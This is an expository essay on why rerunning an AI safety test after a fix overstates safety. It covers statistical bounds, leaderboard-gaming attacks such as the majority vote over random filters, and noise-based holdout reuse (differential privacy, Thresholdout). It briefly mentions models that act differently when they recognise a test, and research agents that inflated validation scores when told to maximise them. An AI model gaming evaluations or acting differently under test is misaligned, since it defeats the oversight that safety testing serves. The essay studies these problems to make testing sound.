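# Adaptive Data Analysis and Test-Set Reuse as a Model for Worn-Out AI Safety Tests

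## What is lost when a safety test is run again after a fix?

Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with conclusions drawn from data the analyst has already looked at. Its usual examples are scientific studies and machine-learning competitions, where people use the result of one analysis to choose the next one on the same data. AI developers do much the same before release when they test a model for harmful behaviour, find failures, change the model and run the test again. The same statistics are relevant to how much anyone can trust the second result.

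Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts, each asking a chatbot for help with something harmful, and the model complies with 40. Engineers read those 40 exchanges, write new training examples, retrain the model and run the same 1,000 prompts again. The model now refuses them all. This result would have been good evidence that failures are rare if it had come from a first run, but it is weaker evidence after the fix. How much weaker depends on what the engineers learned from the first run and how they used it.

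Developers routinely work this way. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for a family of small language models. A red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, reported failures, the training team built datasets to address them, and the two teams repeated the cycle several times. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that xAI ran safety evaluations throughout training, but the published results come from the version finally deployed unless otherwise stated, so readers of such a document see the last result in a series.

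A *test item* is one scenario or question in a test, and *n* is the number of items. The *population* is the full range of situations from which the items are sampled, which in the example is every harmful request that the test's designers might have collected by the same procedure. The developer wants to know the failure rate on the population, *p*, but can observe only the failure rate on the items. A *holdout* is data that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training data and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A *round* is one run of the test together with the fix made in response, and *k* is the number of rounds. *Feedback* is whatever the people or programs making the fix learn from a run, which may be a pass or fail result,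 a score, or the failed items themselves. *Adaptive reuse* means testing a model on the same items whose earlier results helped to shape it. *Adaptive overfitting* is the gap this reuse creates between the score on the test items and the score on fresh items from the same population.

### What a single clean run proves

Suppose that each item is an independent draw from the population and that nobody used the items in building the model. The model passes one item with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them with probability

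$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the failure rate *p* were 1%, a clean run of 1,000 items would happen about four times in 100,000, so such a run all but rules out a rate that high. If *p* were 0.1%, a clean run would happen 37% of the time, so it is weak evidence against that rate. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run has a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$ gives *p* = 0.299%, or roughly one failure in 330 situations.

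For any reasonably large *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication, and warned that a complication absent from a series of patients may still occur. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. Ruling out a 1% harm rate at the 5% error level takes 299 prompts without a failure, and several public tests are large enough for that. But a result of no failures on 520 prompts hardly helps to tell a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because it is 0.77 times as likely at the first rate as at the second. Even a limit of 0.3% allows many failures in a widely used product, since a model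 that meets a million situations of the tested kind could fail in 3,000 of them and still be within the limit.

The *n* in these formulas is the number of independent items, but developers' published figures often count something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, an October 2026 audit of zero and near-zero results in developers' documents, found that an OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times. Neither count can simply be used as *n*. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that there were no failures.

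Repetition also matters because language models usually choose their replies partly at random, so the same prompt can pass in one run and fail in the next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small models on 5,694 safety prompts. One model passed 4,923 of them five times out of five, but 790 of those (about one in six) produced at least one failure in a separate set of 150 runs. For the other model, it was 214 out of 5,610. The bound still holds if *p* means the chance of failure on a random item with a random reply, but a pass on a particular item doesn't show that the model will always pass it. Chance can also make a fix look more effective than it is. If a model fails a prompt one time in five, and happened to fail it in the first run, it will pass in the second run four times out of five even without a fix.

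Most test results are not clean sheets, and for ordinary scores the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Write $\hat p$ for the failure rate on the items. Then for any margin ε,

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 items, the right-hand side falls to 5% at a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The first run in the example had 40 failures, which puts the population rate below 8.3%. The inequality is crude near zero: for a run with no failures, its one-sided version gives an upper limit of 3.9%, while the exact calculation gives 0.3%. This is because it must also hold for failure rates near one half, where scores vary most from sample to sample. But it works for any score between 0 and 1, including graded severity, however the scores are distributed.

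Hoeffding's inequality and the clean-run bound both require the model to be independent of the test items. Both hold the model fixed and consider many possible draws of the items. Most draws contain about the right share of situations on which this model fails, and the inequality limits how often a draw contains too few. This argument no longer applies when somebody picks the model after seeing results on the items. For any list of 1,000 prompts, there are models that refuse exactly those and comply with almost everything else. Someone choosing without seeing results would be extraordinarily unlikely to pick such a model, but someone who can see results on the list may be led straight to one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues make the general point in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that confidence intervals and p-values hold only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data.

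### How a fix breaks the independence

Suppose the engineers install a crude filter that blocks the 40 failed prompts word for word. Leaving aside the randomness of replies, the second run is certain to show no failures, but the failure rate on fresh prompts stays near 4%. Under the formula for a single run, a system with that failure rate would have about a two in a billion billion chance of showing no failures.

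Even a fix made in good faith can run into the same trouble. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has 80 separate kinds of weakness, such as a particular style of role-play or way of disguising a request, and that each kind turns up in one situation out of 2,000. Together they make a failure rate of 4%, which fits the first run. A sample of 1,000 items misses any given kind with probability (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 0.61, so on average the first run exposes only 31 or 32 of the 80 kinds.

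Suppose the engineers fix every kind of weakness they saw, for all prompts of that kind and not just the tested ones. The second run must then show no failures, because the test contains no items of the other kinds. Yet those other kinds still add up to a failure rate of about 2.4%, eight times the limit that a clean run of 1,000 items normally supports, and 1,000 fresh items would produce about 24 failures. The fix removed two-fifths of the failures in the population, but the rerun cannot measure that improvement, because it would also have shown zero failures if the engineers had only blocked the 40 prompts that failed.

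*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "missing mass" for the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed. It points out that without assumptions about how failures are spread, any upper limit set on this probability before the data come in would have to be 100%, because there may always be a long tail of rare weaknesses. The 2.4% figure is not a forecast for any actual model, since real weaknesses overlap and a repair for one kind often helps with others. It does show that a clean rerun can mislead even when nobody has cheated or trained the model on the test items.

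Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, made this point about competitions in which teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data and submit again. Once a team changes its model because of a score, the model depends on the hidden data. Hardt's other example, a company's internal benchmark, is closer to safety testing. Engineers consult the benchmark before each deployment, and repeated use can make it unreliable.

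Published results make it hard to tell how large the effect has been. After several rounds of its cycle, Microsoft tested its models on prompts that the red team had used and found 75% less harmful output, on average, than from versions that predated the cycle. The red team's findings had also guided the training data, so the 75% is good evidence that the fixes dealt with much of what the red team raised, but probably a somewhat generous estimate for attacks that the red team had not thought of. *ARES* (2026), which describes a system that finds attacks on a model and repairs it automatically, reports that the share of attacks exposing a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second round of red-teaming, and takes the fall as proof that the repair was comprehensive. A fall that steep is unlikely to be luck, but the second round shows that the repair was comprehensive only to the extent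 that its attacks differ from those that shaped the repair.

A new sample restores the single-run bound. If the developer settles on the repaired model and then draws 1,000 items that played no part in the repair, a run with no failures again means a failure rate below about 0.3%. But every round needs another 1,000 items, which is expensive when each takes an expert a day to write, so developers are tempted to reuse the old ones. The bound that a fixed test can still support after many rounds has to be calculated separately.

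### Many tries, guided tries and leaked items

People tend to put any inflated test score down to "overfitting", which runs together three different faults.

*Multiple testing* makes a lucky pass more likely as the number of tests grows. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the repaired model, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and tests each on its own fresh set of 1,000 items. Any one version has a 5% chance of a clean run, but the chance that at least one of the 20 comes out clean is about 64%. If the developer publishes only that version's result, the published zero is mostly luck. The correction is well understood and widens the margin of error fairly little. For 20 models that the developer fixed in advance and ran on the same 1,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality with an allowance for the number of models raises the margin from 4.3 points to 5.8; for 1,000 models it gives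 7.3. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that for *k* models chosen independently of a test with *n* items, the margin grows only with the square root of (log *k*)/*n*. Stopping early is also a form of multiple testing, because a tester who looks at the results after every item and stops at a favourable moment has in effect run many tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* handles this with a limit that holds at every possible stopping time at once.

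Testing becomes *adaptive* when earlier results guide later tries. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that improve themselves against a fixed benchmark. They distinguish adaptive dependence from two other sources of false improvements, picking the luckiest of several candidates and testing over many rounds. Those two would produce false improvements even if every round had fresh data, while adaptive dependence comes only from reuse, because the later candidates depend on the test items. One would then have to count not just the models the developer ran but all those the developer might have run if earlier results had been different, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

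*Contamination* means that the test items, or close copies of them, get into the training data. In the example, this would happen if an engineer pasted the 40 failed prompts, with suitable refusals, into the training set. It can also happen by accident when text collected from the web includes a public test, which can spoil even the first run. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) treats training directly on the test set as the extreme case of adapting to it, and tuning on its scores as a milder form. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows how much worse the extreme case can be. The researchers gave AI agents that do research direct access to the validation data, a holdout for comparing models during development, and told them to maximize their score on it at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the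 validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents never saw.

Keeping the test items secret guards against contamination but not adaptivity, because developers can use a score or a list of failure types to guide a fix without seeing the prompts. Correcting for the number of runs addresses only multiple testing.

### Fresh items and the situations that matter

When a model does worse on a new test than on the old one, adaptive overfitting is only one possible reason. Recht and colleagues divide the drop in score into an adaptivity gap between the old test items and the population they came from, a distribution gap between that population and the one behind the new test, and ordinary sampling error in the new test. Similarly, a clean rerun of a safety test leaves open whether the repaired model would also pass fresh items of the same kind, and whether it would behave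 well in the situations that matter, where users, tools and stakes may differ from anything the test's designers had in mind.

A large enough fresh sample shows how the model performs on items of the same kind, but not how it will behave in deployment if the items came from the wrong population or the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Kaur therefore lists three separate requirements for a safety claim: a sufficient sample, a match between test and deployment, and evidence that the model has acquired a safety property rather than learned to pass the test.

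A clean test record can support very different claims about deployment, even when every number in it is sound. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps to carry out a dangerous task and that fails all ten trials at each step. Suppose the developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, an assumption the test does not check.

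## How fast can reuse mislead in the worst case?

Suppose a test for a content filter has 1,000 messages, half harmful and half harmless, with secret labels. Anyone may submit a guess for each message and learn what share of the guesses are right. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to raise this score without reading the messages. The paper uses it to test a new scoring rule for machine-learning competitions, but the method also gives a simple measure of how much damage reuse can do when someone deliberately exploits it.

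### A majority vote of worthless filters

The submitter builds *k* filters that label every possible message by coin toss, and submits each filter's answers. Each filter has a true accuracy of 50%, but on a test of *n* = 1,000 items their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.6 percentage points. The submitter keeps the filters that scored above 50% and reverses every label of the others, which turns a score of 48% into 52%. The final submission is a majority vote, which labels a message harmful if most of the *k* filters do after the reversals.

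The gain depends on how far a random score typically lies from half. For a bell-shaped distribution the average distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, which here comes to 1.26 points. After the reversals every filter is on the right side of half, so its average score on the test is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\approx 51.26\%.$$

Now take a single test item. Each filter votes correctly on it with a probability of 51.26%, and the votes are independent because the submitter drew the filters separately. With 100 filters, the number of correct votes averages 51.26 with a standard deviation of 5. The average is therefore a quarter of a standard deviation above the 50 votes needed, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. With 400 filters the average is 205 and the standard deviation is 10, so the lead has grown to half a standard deviation and the majority is right about 69% of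 the time. In general the expected score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\;\approx\;\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and the approximation holds while *k* is well below *n*. Four times as many submissions roughly double the gain. The true accuracy is still 50%, because on a fresh message the votes are coin tosses that have nothing to do with the right label.

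Blum and Hardt's version drops the losing sheets, which leaves about half as many voters and lowers the scores to about 57% and 64%. In their experiment, 4,000 of 12,000 random labels determined the public score. The final sheet did far better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. Hardt (2017) proved in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that the gain is of order √(*k*/*n*) for any scoring method that reports something very close to the score on the test items, as long as *k* is no larger than *n*.

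This can happen without anyone cheating. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives the example of an analyst who checks which of many features predict a label better than chance, keeps those that do, and lets them vote. If none of the features is really related to the label, this is the same as the majority-vote attack. The earlier chatbot test has no secret labels to discover, since the right response to every prompt is a refusal. But an engineer who tries 100 small changes to the training data, keeps each one that lowers the failure count, and merges them all is also adding up lucky results. How much the score improves depends on how the changes combine.

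A test is easiest to attack when each item has only two possible answers. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), an attacker who starts with no idea of the right answers needs about *m* times as many submissions for the same gain when each item has *m* possible answers. Starting from a decent model removes some of that protection by narrowing down the plausible answers.

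### Why guided tries cost more than fixed ones

Compare a developer who fixes *k* models in advance and runs all of them on the same items. Hoeffding's inequality, with the chance of error multiplied by *k* and set equal to a tolerated level δ, gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 items, 100 models and δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.4 points. The errors of the 100 submitted filters would normally all fall within this margin, but the majority vote built from them is off by 10 points on average.

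| Submissions (*n* = 1,000) | Margin for models fixed in advance | Typical score of the best single coin-toss filter | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 55% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 55% | 79% |

Picking the best of many filters soon brings little further gain in the score, because very lucky scores are rare, but combining them keeps raising it because each filter adds a little information about the secret labels.

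The same formula applies to the majority vote if one counts every sheet the submitter might have sent. Each of the *k* filters either keeps its labels or has them reversed, depending on the scores, so there are 2^*k* possible votes. Replacing *k* with 2^*k* makes the logarithm a multiple of *k*, and the margin for 100 filters rises to 19 points, about twice what the attack achieves. In both cases the error is at most about √(log *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of candidates. A developer with a fixed list adds one candidate per submission, so the error grows with the square root of log *k*, but one who acts on the scores can double the number each time, so the error grows with the square root of *k*.

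Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores, but adding more rounds that use earlier scores does not worsen the order of growth. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) cites an upper bound of order √(*k*/*n*) for plain averages that holds for two or more rounds, provided that the organizer suitably rounds off the answers it returns. More rounds can still help an attacker who can make many submissions. An attacker who changes one answer at a time learns one label per submission from whether the score rises or falls. This method is slower than the majority vote at first, catches up at about 400 submissions, and gets every label right after about 1,000.

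The rounding matters because an exact answer can reveal a lot about the sample. Smith describes an analyst who chooses a first query so that the last digits of the answer identify every item in the sample. The second query assigns 1 to those items and 0 to everything else. Its average is 1 on the sample and close to 0 in the population, so two queries are enough to produce nearly the largest possible error. A pass rate on 1,000 items can take only 1,001 values, so a single pass rate can't reveal that much.

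Smith also considers an organizer who divides the test into *k* parts and uses each part once. Each answer then comes from *n*/*k* fresh items, and the error is of order √(*k* log *k*/*n*). In the worst case, then, reusing the whole test and reporting the plain score each time is hardly better than dividing it. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, show that keeping every plain average within α of the truth takes about (log *k*)/α² items if the questions are fixed, and about *k*/α² if they are adaptive.

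### What no way of answering can avoid

An organizer could add noise to the scores, round them, or compute them from only part of the data. Each of these might give the analyst less to exploit, so theorists have asked how well any possible method could work. They study *statistical queries*, which are requests for the average of some quantity over a population, such as a model's failure rate. The organizer must answer *k* queries from a sample of *n* items, and fails if any answer is off by more than a set margin, such as 10 points.

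Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about *n*³ adaptive queries from *n* items. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*², so answering *k* adaptive queries requires at least on the order of √*k* items. Both proofs assume, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. When each item is a very long record (about *n*² bits in Steinke and Ullman's version), the limits hold without this assumption, even for an organizer with unlimited computing power.

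Methods that add noise can answer about *n*² queries, so for a fixed margin the limit is essentially exact. This is far more than plain scores allow. On 1,000 items, *n*² is a million (the proofs leave constant factors open), while the majority vote needs only about 100 submissions to produce a 10-point gap. But the adaptive limit grows much more slowly with the number of items than the limit for queries fixed in advance. With a 10-point margin and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality permits about 12 million fixed queries on 1,000 items and about 10^85 on 10,000 items, while the adaptive limit rises only a hundredfold.

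The proofs use an idea from the fight against film piracy. A company can put a different pattern of hidden marks in each customer's copy of a film. Pirates may mix their copies to disguise the pattern, but wherever all their copies have the same mark, the leaked version must have it too. The cryptographers Boneh and Shaw designed patterns, called fingerprinting codes, that let the company trace at least one of the pirates even from a mixed copy.

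In the attack on a test, the analyst plays the company, the situations in the population are the customers, and the *n* situations used as test items are the pirates. For each query, the analyst marks every situation 0 or 1 and asks for the average mark. Suppose for now that the organizer can see only the marks on the test items. An accurate answer must at least be close to 1 when every mark is 1, and close to 0 when every mark is 0. This weak requirement is enough to make the answers correlate slightly with the marks on the test items. The analyst therefore keeps a running tally for every situation, raising it when the mark agrees with the answer and lowering it when it does not.

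Situations outside the test agree only by chance, so after *k* queries their tallies have drifted about √*k* from zero. Each query also adds a roughly constant amount of extra agreement that is split among the *n* test items, so after *k* queries each item's tally has risen by about *k*/*n*. The test items stand out once *k*/*n* exceeds √*k*, which takes about *n*² queries.

Once the analyst has identified a test item, that item gives the organizer no information about later queries, much as a streaming company could cancel a pirate's subscription between episodes. The useful sample shrinks until the organizer can only guess the answers. Hardt and Ullman restarted the tracing for each of the *n* items, using about *n*² queries each time, so they needed about *n*³ in total. Steinke and Ullman traced all the items in one continuous process.

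In reality the organizer could also read the definition of a query and work out the marks on situations outside the test. To prevent this, the analyst encrypts the marks and builds the population so that each situation contains only the key to its own mark. The organizer then holds keys only for the test items. This step relies on the assumption about hard-to-invert functions.

### How the limit depends on accuracy

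The √*k* limit applies to a fixed margin. For a smaller margin α, Steinke and Ullman's attack shows that √*k*/α items are necessary, while the best method known to Bassily and colleagues needed about √*k*/α². At a margin of 5 points, the second number is 20 times the first.

Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, closed a similar gap for populations with a known, finite number of possible situations, |*X*|. They fitted the fingerprinting argument to the geometry of the particular set of queries, where earlier proofs had relied on queries that came with the code. For *Q* adaptive queries, they showed that the number of items must be at least about

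$$\frac{\sqrt{\log|X|}\,\cdot\log Q}{\alpha^{3}},$$

up to a factor of log(1/α). Existing methods already achieved this. The result requires every answer to be close to the average on the test items as well as to the average in the population. If only the population matters, Lyu and Talwar's bound is weaker by a factor of 1/α, and they left open whether the extra factor could be recovered.

In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* that it could not. Their method needs about √*k*/α + 1/α² test items, ignoring logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the limit from the original attacks. They also checked the results by computer in the proof language Lean. For 10,000 queries and a margin of 5 points, again ignoring logarithmic factors, the formula gives 2,400 items, while the older one gave 40,000.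 Lyu and Talwar cite an earlier proof that an organizer whose answers must also stay close to the actual test score still needs √*k*/α² items.

Part of the advantage over plain scores has to come from randomness. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any deterministic way of answering after about *n* log *n* queries. The analyst can predict how the organizer would answer for each possible sample, and so can choose queries whose answers each rule out a constant fraction of the remaining samples. Giving the organizer *b* random bits postpones failure by only about *b* queries, so answering *n*² queries takes a great deal of randomness. If the analyst has ordinary computing power, standard cryptographic tools can substitute for that randomness.

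### Does the worst case assume too much?

Elder (2017), in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis*, objected that the lower bounds depend on the analyst knowing much more than the organizer. In the fingerprinting attack, the analyst knows the whole population, and has even planted encryption keys in it, while the organizer has only a sample. Analysts normally query data because they don't know the population, and Elder points out that a competitor who already knew it would have no reason to enter the competition.

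Elder therefore gave both sides the same prior beliefs about the population. This rules out the fingerprinting attack, but adaptive queries still do harm. If the organizer answers with the best estimate based on the shared beliefs and the data, an analyst can force a wrong answer after a number of queries roughly proportional to *n*. Adding noise to that estimate or rounding it does not always help. On one specially built problem, every method that answers with some function of the best estimate fails after about *n*⁴ queries. This limit is much looser than *n*² and applies only to methods of that kind, though they include counterparts of all the methods proposed up to then.

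Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, addressed the objection and recovered most of the original limit. In their version, one program chooses the population and a separate program, with no inside information, asks the queries. The analyst first uses ordinary queries to extract a public key from the data, and can then encrypt marks for any situation without holding the secret keys. If public-key cryptography is secure, this attack restores the *n*² limit for every computationally efficient method. They also proved that no attack with this structure can defeat an organizer with unlimited computing power, so that case is still open. Elder had already criticized an earlier attempt along these lines for hiding the same imbalance behind a computation that the organizer cannot carry out. That criticism seems to apply to the newer attack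 too, although real organizers do have limited computing power.

The objection removes the main reason to expect ordinary analysis to hit the *n*² limit, since few real populations contain hidden keys. It is much less reassuring for an organizer who reports plain scores. Someone who knew that the filters were coin tosses could correctly answer 50% every time, but organizers compute plain scores without using that knowledge. The majority vote therefore still gains √(*k*/*n*), even if the submitter knows nothing about the messages.

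Elder's point about the competitor also depends on the analyst wanting to learn something. A developer may run a safety test to convince a regulator or a customer, and could then want a clean result even if it already has a good idea of the true failure rate. Such a developer would have both the knowledge and the motive that the worst case requires. Most developers who rerun a test after a fix, however, are not trying to extract its items, and heavily reused public benchmarks have shown much less inflation than the majority vote can produce.

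## How does adding noise let a holdout be reused?

The majority-vote attack works because each exact score shows how lucky a filter was on the test items. An organizer can weaken the attack by adding random noise to every score before release. On the 1,000-message test, luck moves a worthless filter's score by only about 1.6 points, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 points hides most of it. The submitter now often reverses the wrong filters, and a vote of 100 filters scores about 53% on the test items instead of 60%. Getting back to 60% would take about eleven times as many filters. But honest participants also get scores that are typically several points off.

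This calculation covers only one attack. To choose noise that works against every strategy, theorists borrowed a definition from research on privacy.

### What differential privacy requires

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a group of people, such as hospital patients, without exposing any one of them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that the same property protects a dataset from reuse. Let *M* be an algorithm that reads a dataset and uses some randomness to produce an output. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *S* and *S′* that differ in one item, and for every set *E* of possible outputs,

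$$P[M(S)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(S')\in E]+\delta.$$

So replacing one test item can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. (Since ε now has this meaning, α stands for the margin of error from here on.)

An exact score does not meet this definition. If a model passes 960 of 1,000 items and replacing one item would raise that to 961, the output "96.1%" is impossible on one dataset and certain on the other. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution to the score meets the definition. The noise's density falls by a factor of *e* for each distance *b* from the centre, and replacing one item moves the score by at most 1/*n*. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most *e*^(1/(*nb*)), which makes ε equal to 1/(*nb*). With 1,000 items and a *b* of one percentage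 point, ε is 0.1.

The definition suits repeated testing because any further computation on a private output is private too. A developer can study the released scores, discuss them and design the next model around them without weakening the guarantee. The cost does build up over several answers. If each of *k* answers has privacy parameter ε, the whole series has at most *k*ε, and a sharper calculation gives

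$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

in return for a further allowance δ′. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.001 each, simple addition gives 10, while this formula gives 0.54 with a δ′ of one in a million. The leaks from separate draws of noise partly cancel, much as the steps of a random walk do, so the total grows roughly with the square root of *k*.

Adding noise to the scores doesn't protect the holdout if engineers can also learn about it in other ways. An engineer who reads a failed prompt, for example, knows that test item exactly, however much noise the organizer adds.

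### Why a private process cannot overfit

Suppose a private process looks at the test items and picks a model. Because the process is private, it would pick any given model almost as often if one test item were swapped with a fresh situation from the population. Both are random draws, so the swapped test was as likely to arise as the original. After the swap, the original item plays no part in the choice, so it serves as a fresh one. The probability that the chosen model passes an item from its own test is therefore at most *e*^ε times the probability that it passes a fresh one, plus δ. On average, the test pass rate exceeds the population pass rate by at most *e*^ε − 1 + δ. With δ negligible, that is 1 percentage point for ε = 0.01 and 10.5 percentage points for ε = 0.1.

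For example, privacy rules out the filter that blocks 40 failed prompts word for word. A process that had never seen a particular prompt would almost never produce a filter with that exact wording, and privacy keeps the chance almost as small when the prompt is in the test.

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) credits this observation about averages to the computer scientist Frank McSherry. A developer needs a stronger guarantee, one that holds in nearly every case. The *transfer theorem* provides it: if the released answers are close to the scores on the test items, and the process that produced them is private, then with high probability all the answers are also close to the population values. Dwork and colleagues proved the original version, and Bassily and colleagues later tightened it. Jung and colleagues give a simpler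 proof based on a thought experiment.

The transcript is the full record of queries and answers. Many different sets of test items could have produced the same transcript, some with higher probability than others. After the last answer, we could discard the real test and draw a replacement from these possible tests, using each one's probability given the transcript. The replacement and the transcript would have the same joint distribution as the real test and the transcript. So if the answers are nearly always close to the scores on the real test, they are also nearly always close to the scores on the replacement. But the answers are fixed before the replacement is drawn, so they can be close to the scores on most replacements only if they are close to the average score over all of them.

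Privacy then links that average to the population. By Bayes' rule, the transcript makes a particular situation more likely to be a test item by the same factor by which its presence in the test makes the transcript more likely. Privacy limits this factor to *e*^ε, so the average over possible tests differs from the population value by at most *e*^ε − 1. Suppose δ is zero, and the chance that any answer is more than α from the score on the test items is at most β. Then, for any positive *c*,

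$$P\big(\text{some answer is off by more than } \alpha+c+e^{\varepsilon}-1\big)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{c}.$$

A positive δ adds a similar term to each side.

### How many items the noise saves

The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each score. More noise makes the process more private but the answers less accurate. After *k* queries the privacy parameter is about √*k*/(*n*σ), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a total error of about α, both σ and the privacy parameter must be of order α, so *n* must be about √*k*/α². The first version of the theorem required √*k*/α^2.5, which Bassily and colleagues improved to √*k*/α².

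*Data splitting* uses a separate part of the test for each query. It needs no noise, but it requires about *k*/α² items, while queries fixed in advance require only about (log *k*)/α². With noise, the number of items needed for adaptive queries grows with the square root of *k* rather than linearly, which is close to the best that any efficient method can do on arbitrary populations.

These formulas leave out constants, which matter a great deal for tests of ordinary size. The table below shows how many items are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every answer is within 10 points of the truth. The last column uses the formula Jung and colleagues derived for the Gaussian mechanism, and the other two use Hoeffding's inequality.

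| Queries | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, data splitting | Adaptive, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,000 | 79,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6.4 million | 920,000 |

For an organizer who wants a guarantee against every strategy, splitting the data works better on small problems, and adding noise becomes better at about 300 queries and 145,000 items. Older proofs put the crossover much higher. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, name this weakness as a major reason practitioners had not adopted the methods.

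Better proofs can close only part of the gap. Rogers and colleagues designed an attack on the Gaussian mechanism and ran it on 5,000 items with up to 50,000 queries. The typical error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of the error their bound allowed, so no better proof could lower the bound by more than that factor in that setting. Larger improvements have to come from assuming less hostile queries, or from counting only the queries that do damage against the limit.

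### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, took the second route with an algorithm called Thresholdout. It uses two samples from the same population. The analyst may study the training set freely, but only the algorithm can read the holdout. The organizer chooses a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. Thresholdout then works as follows:

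1. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to *T* to get a working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, it stops if the budget has run out. Otherwise it computes the average on the training set and on the holdout, and draws fresh noise of scale 4σ to add to the working threshold for this comparison.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, with no noise added.
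4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, deducts one from the budget, and draws a new working threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a filter scores 63% on the training set. If it scores 61% on the holdout, the analyst most likely gets 63% and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If it scores 50% on the holdout, the analyst gets a number near 50%, and the budget falls by one. The comparison with the threshold needs noise because otherwise an analyst could construct a query whose gap between training and holdout scores is so close to the threshold that a single holdout item decides the reply.

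The privacy parameter for the whole exchange is at most 2*B*/(σ*n*), however many queries the analyst asks. Queries on which the training set and the holdout agree have almost no effect on how large the holdout must be. For a fixed margin, the required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and, once the budget *B* is large, roughly with the square root of *B*. Thresholdout can therefore answer a number of queries exponential in *n*, as long as fewer than about *n*² of them overfit the training set.

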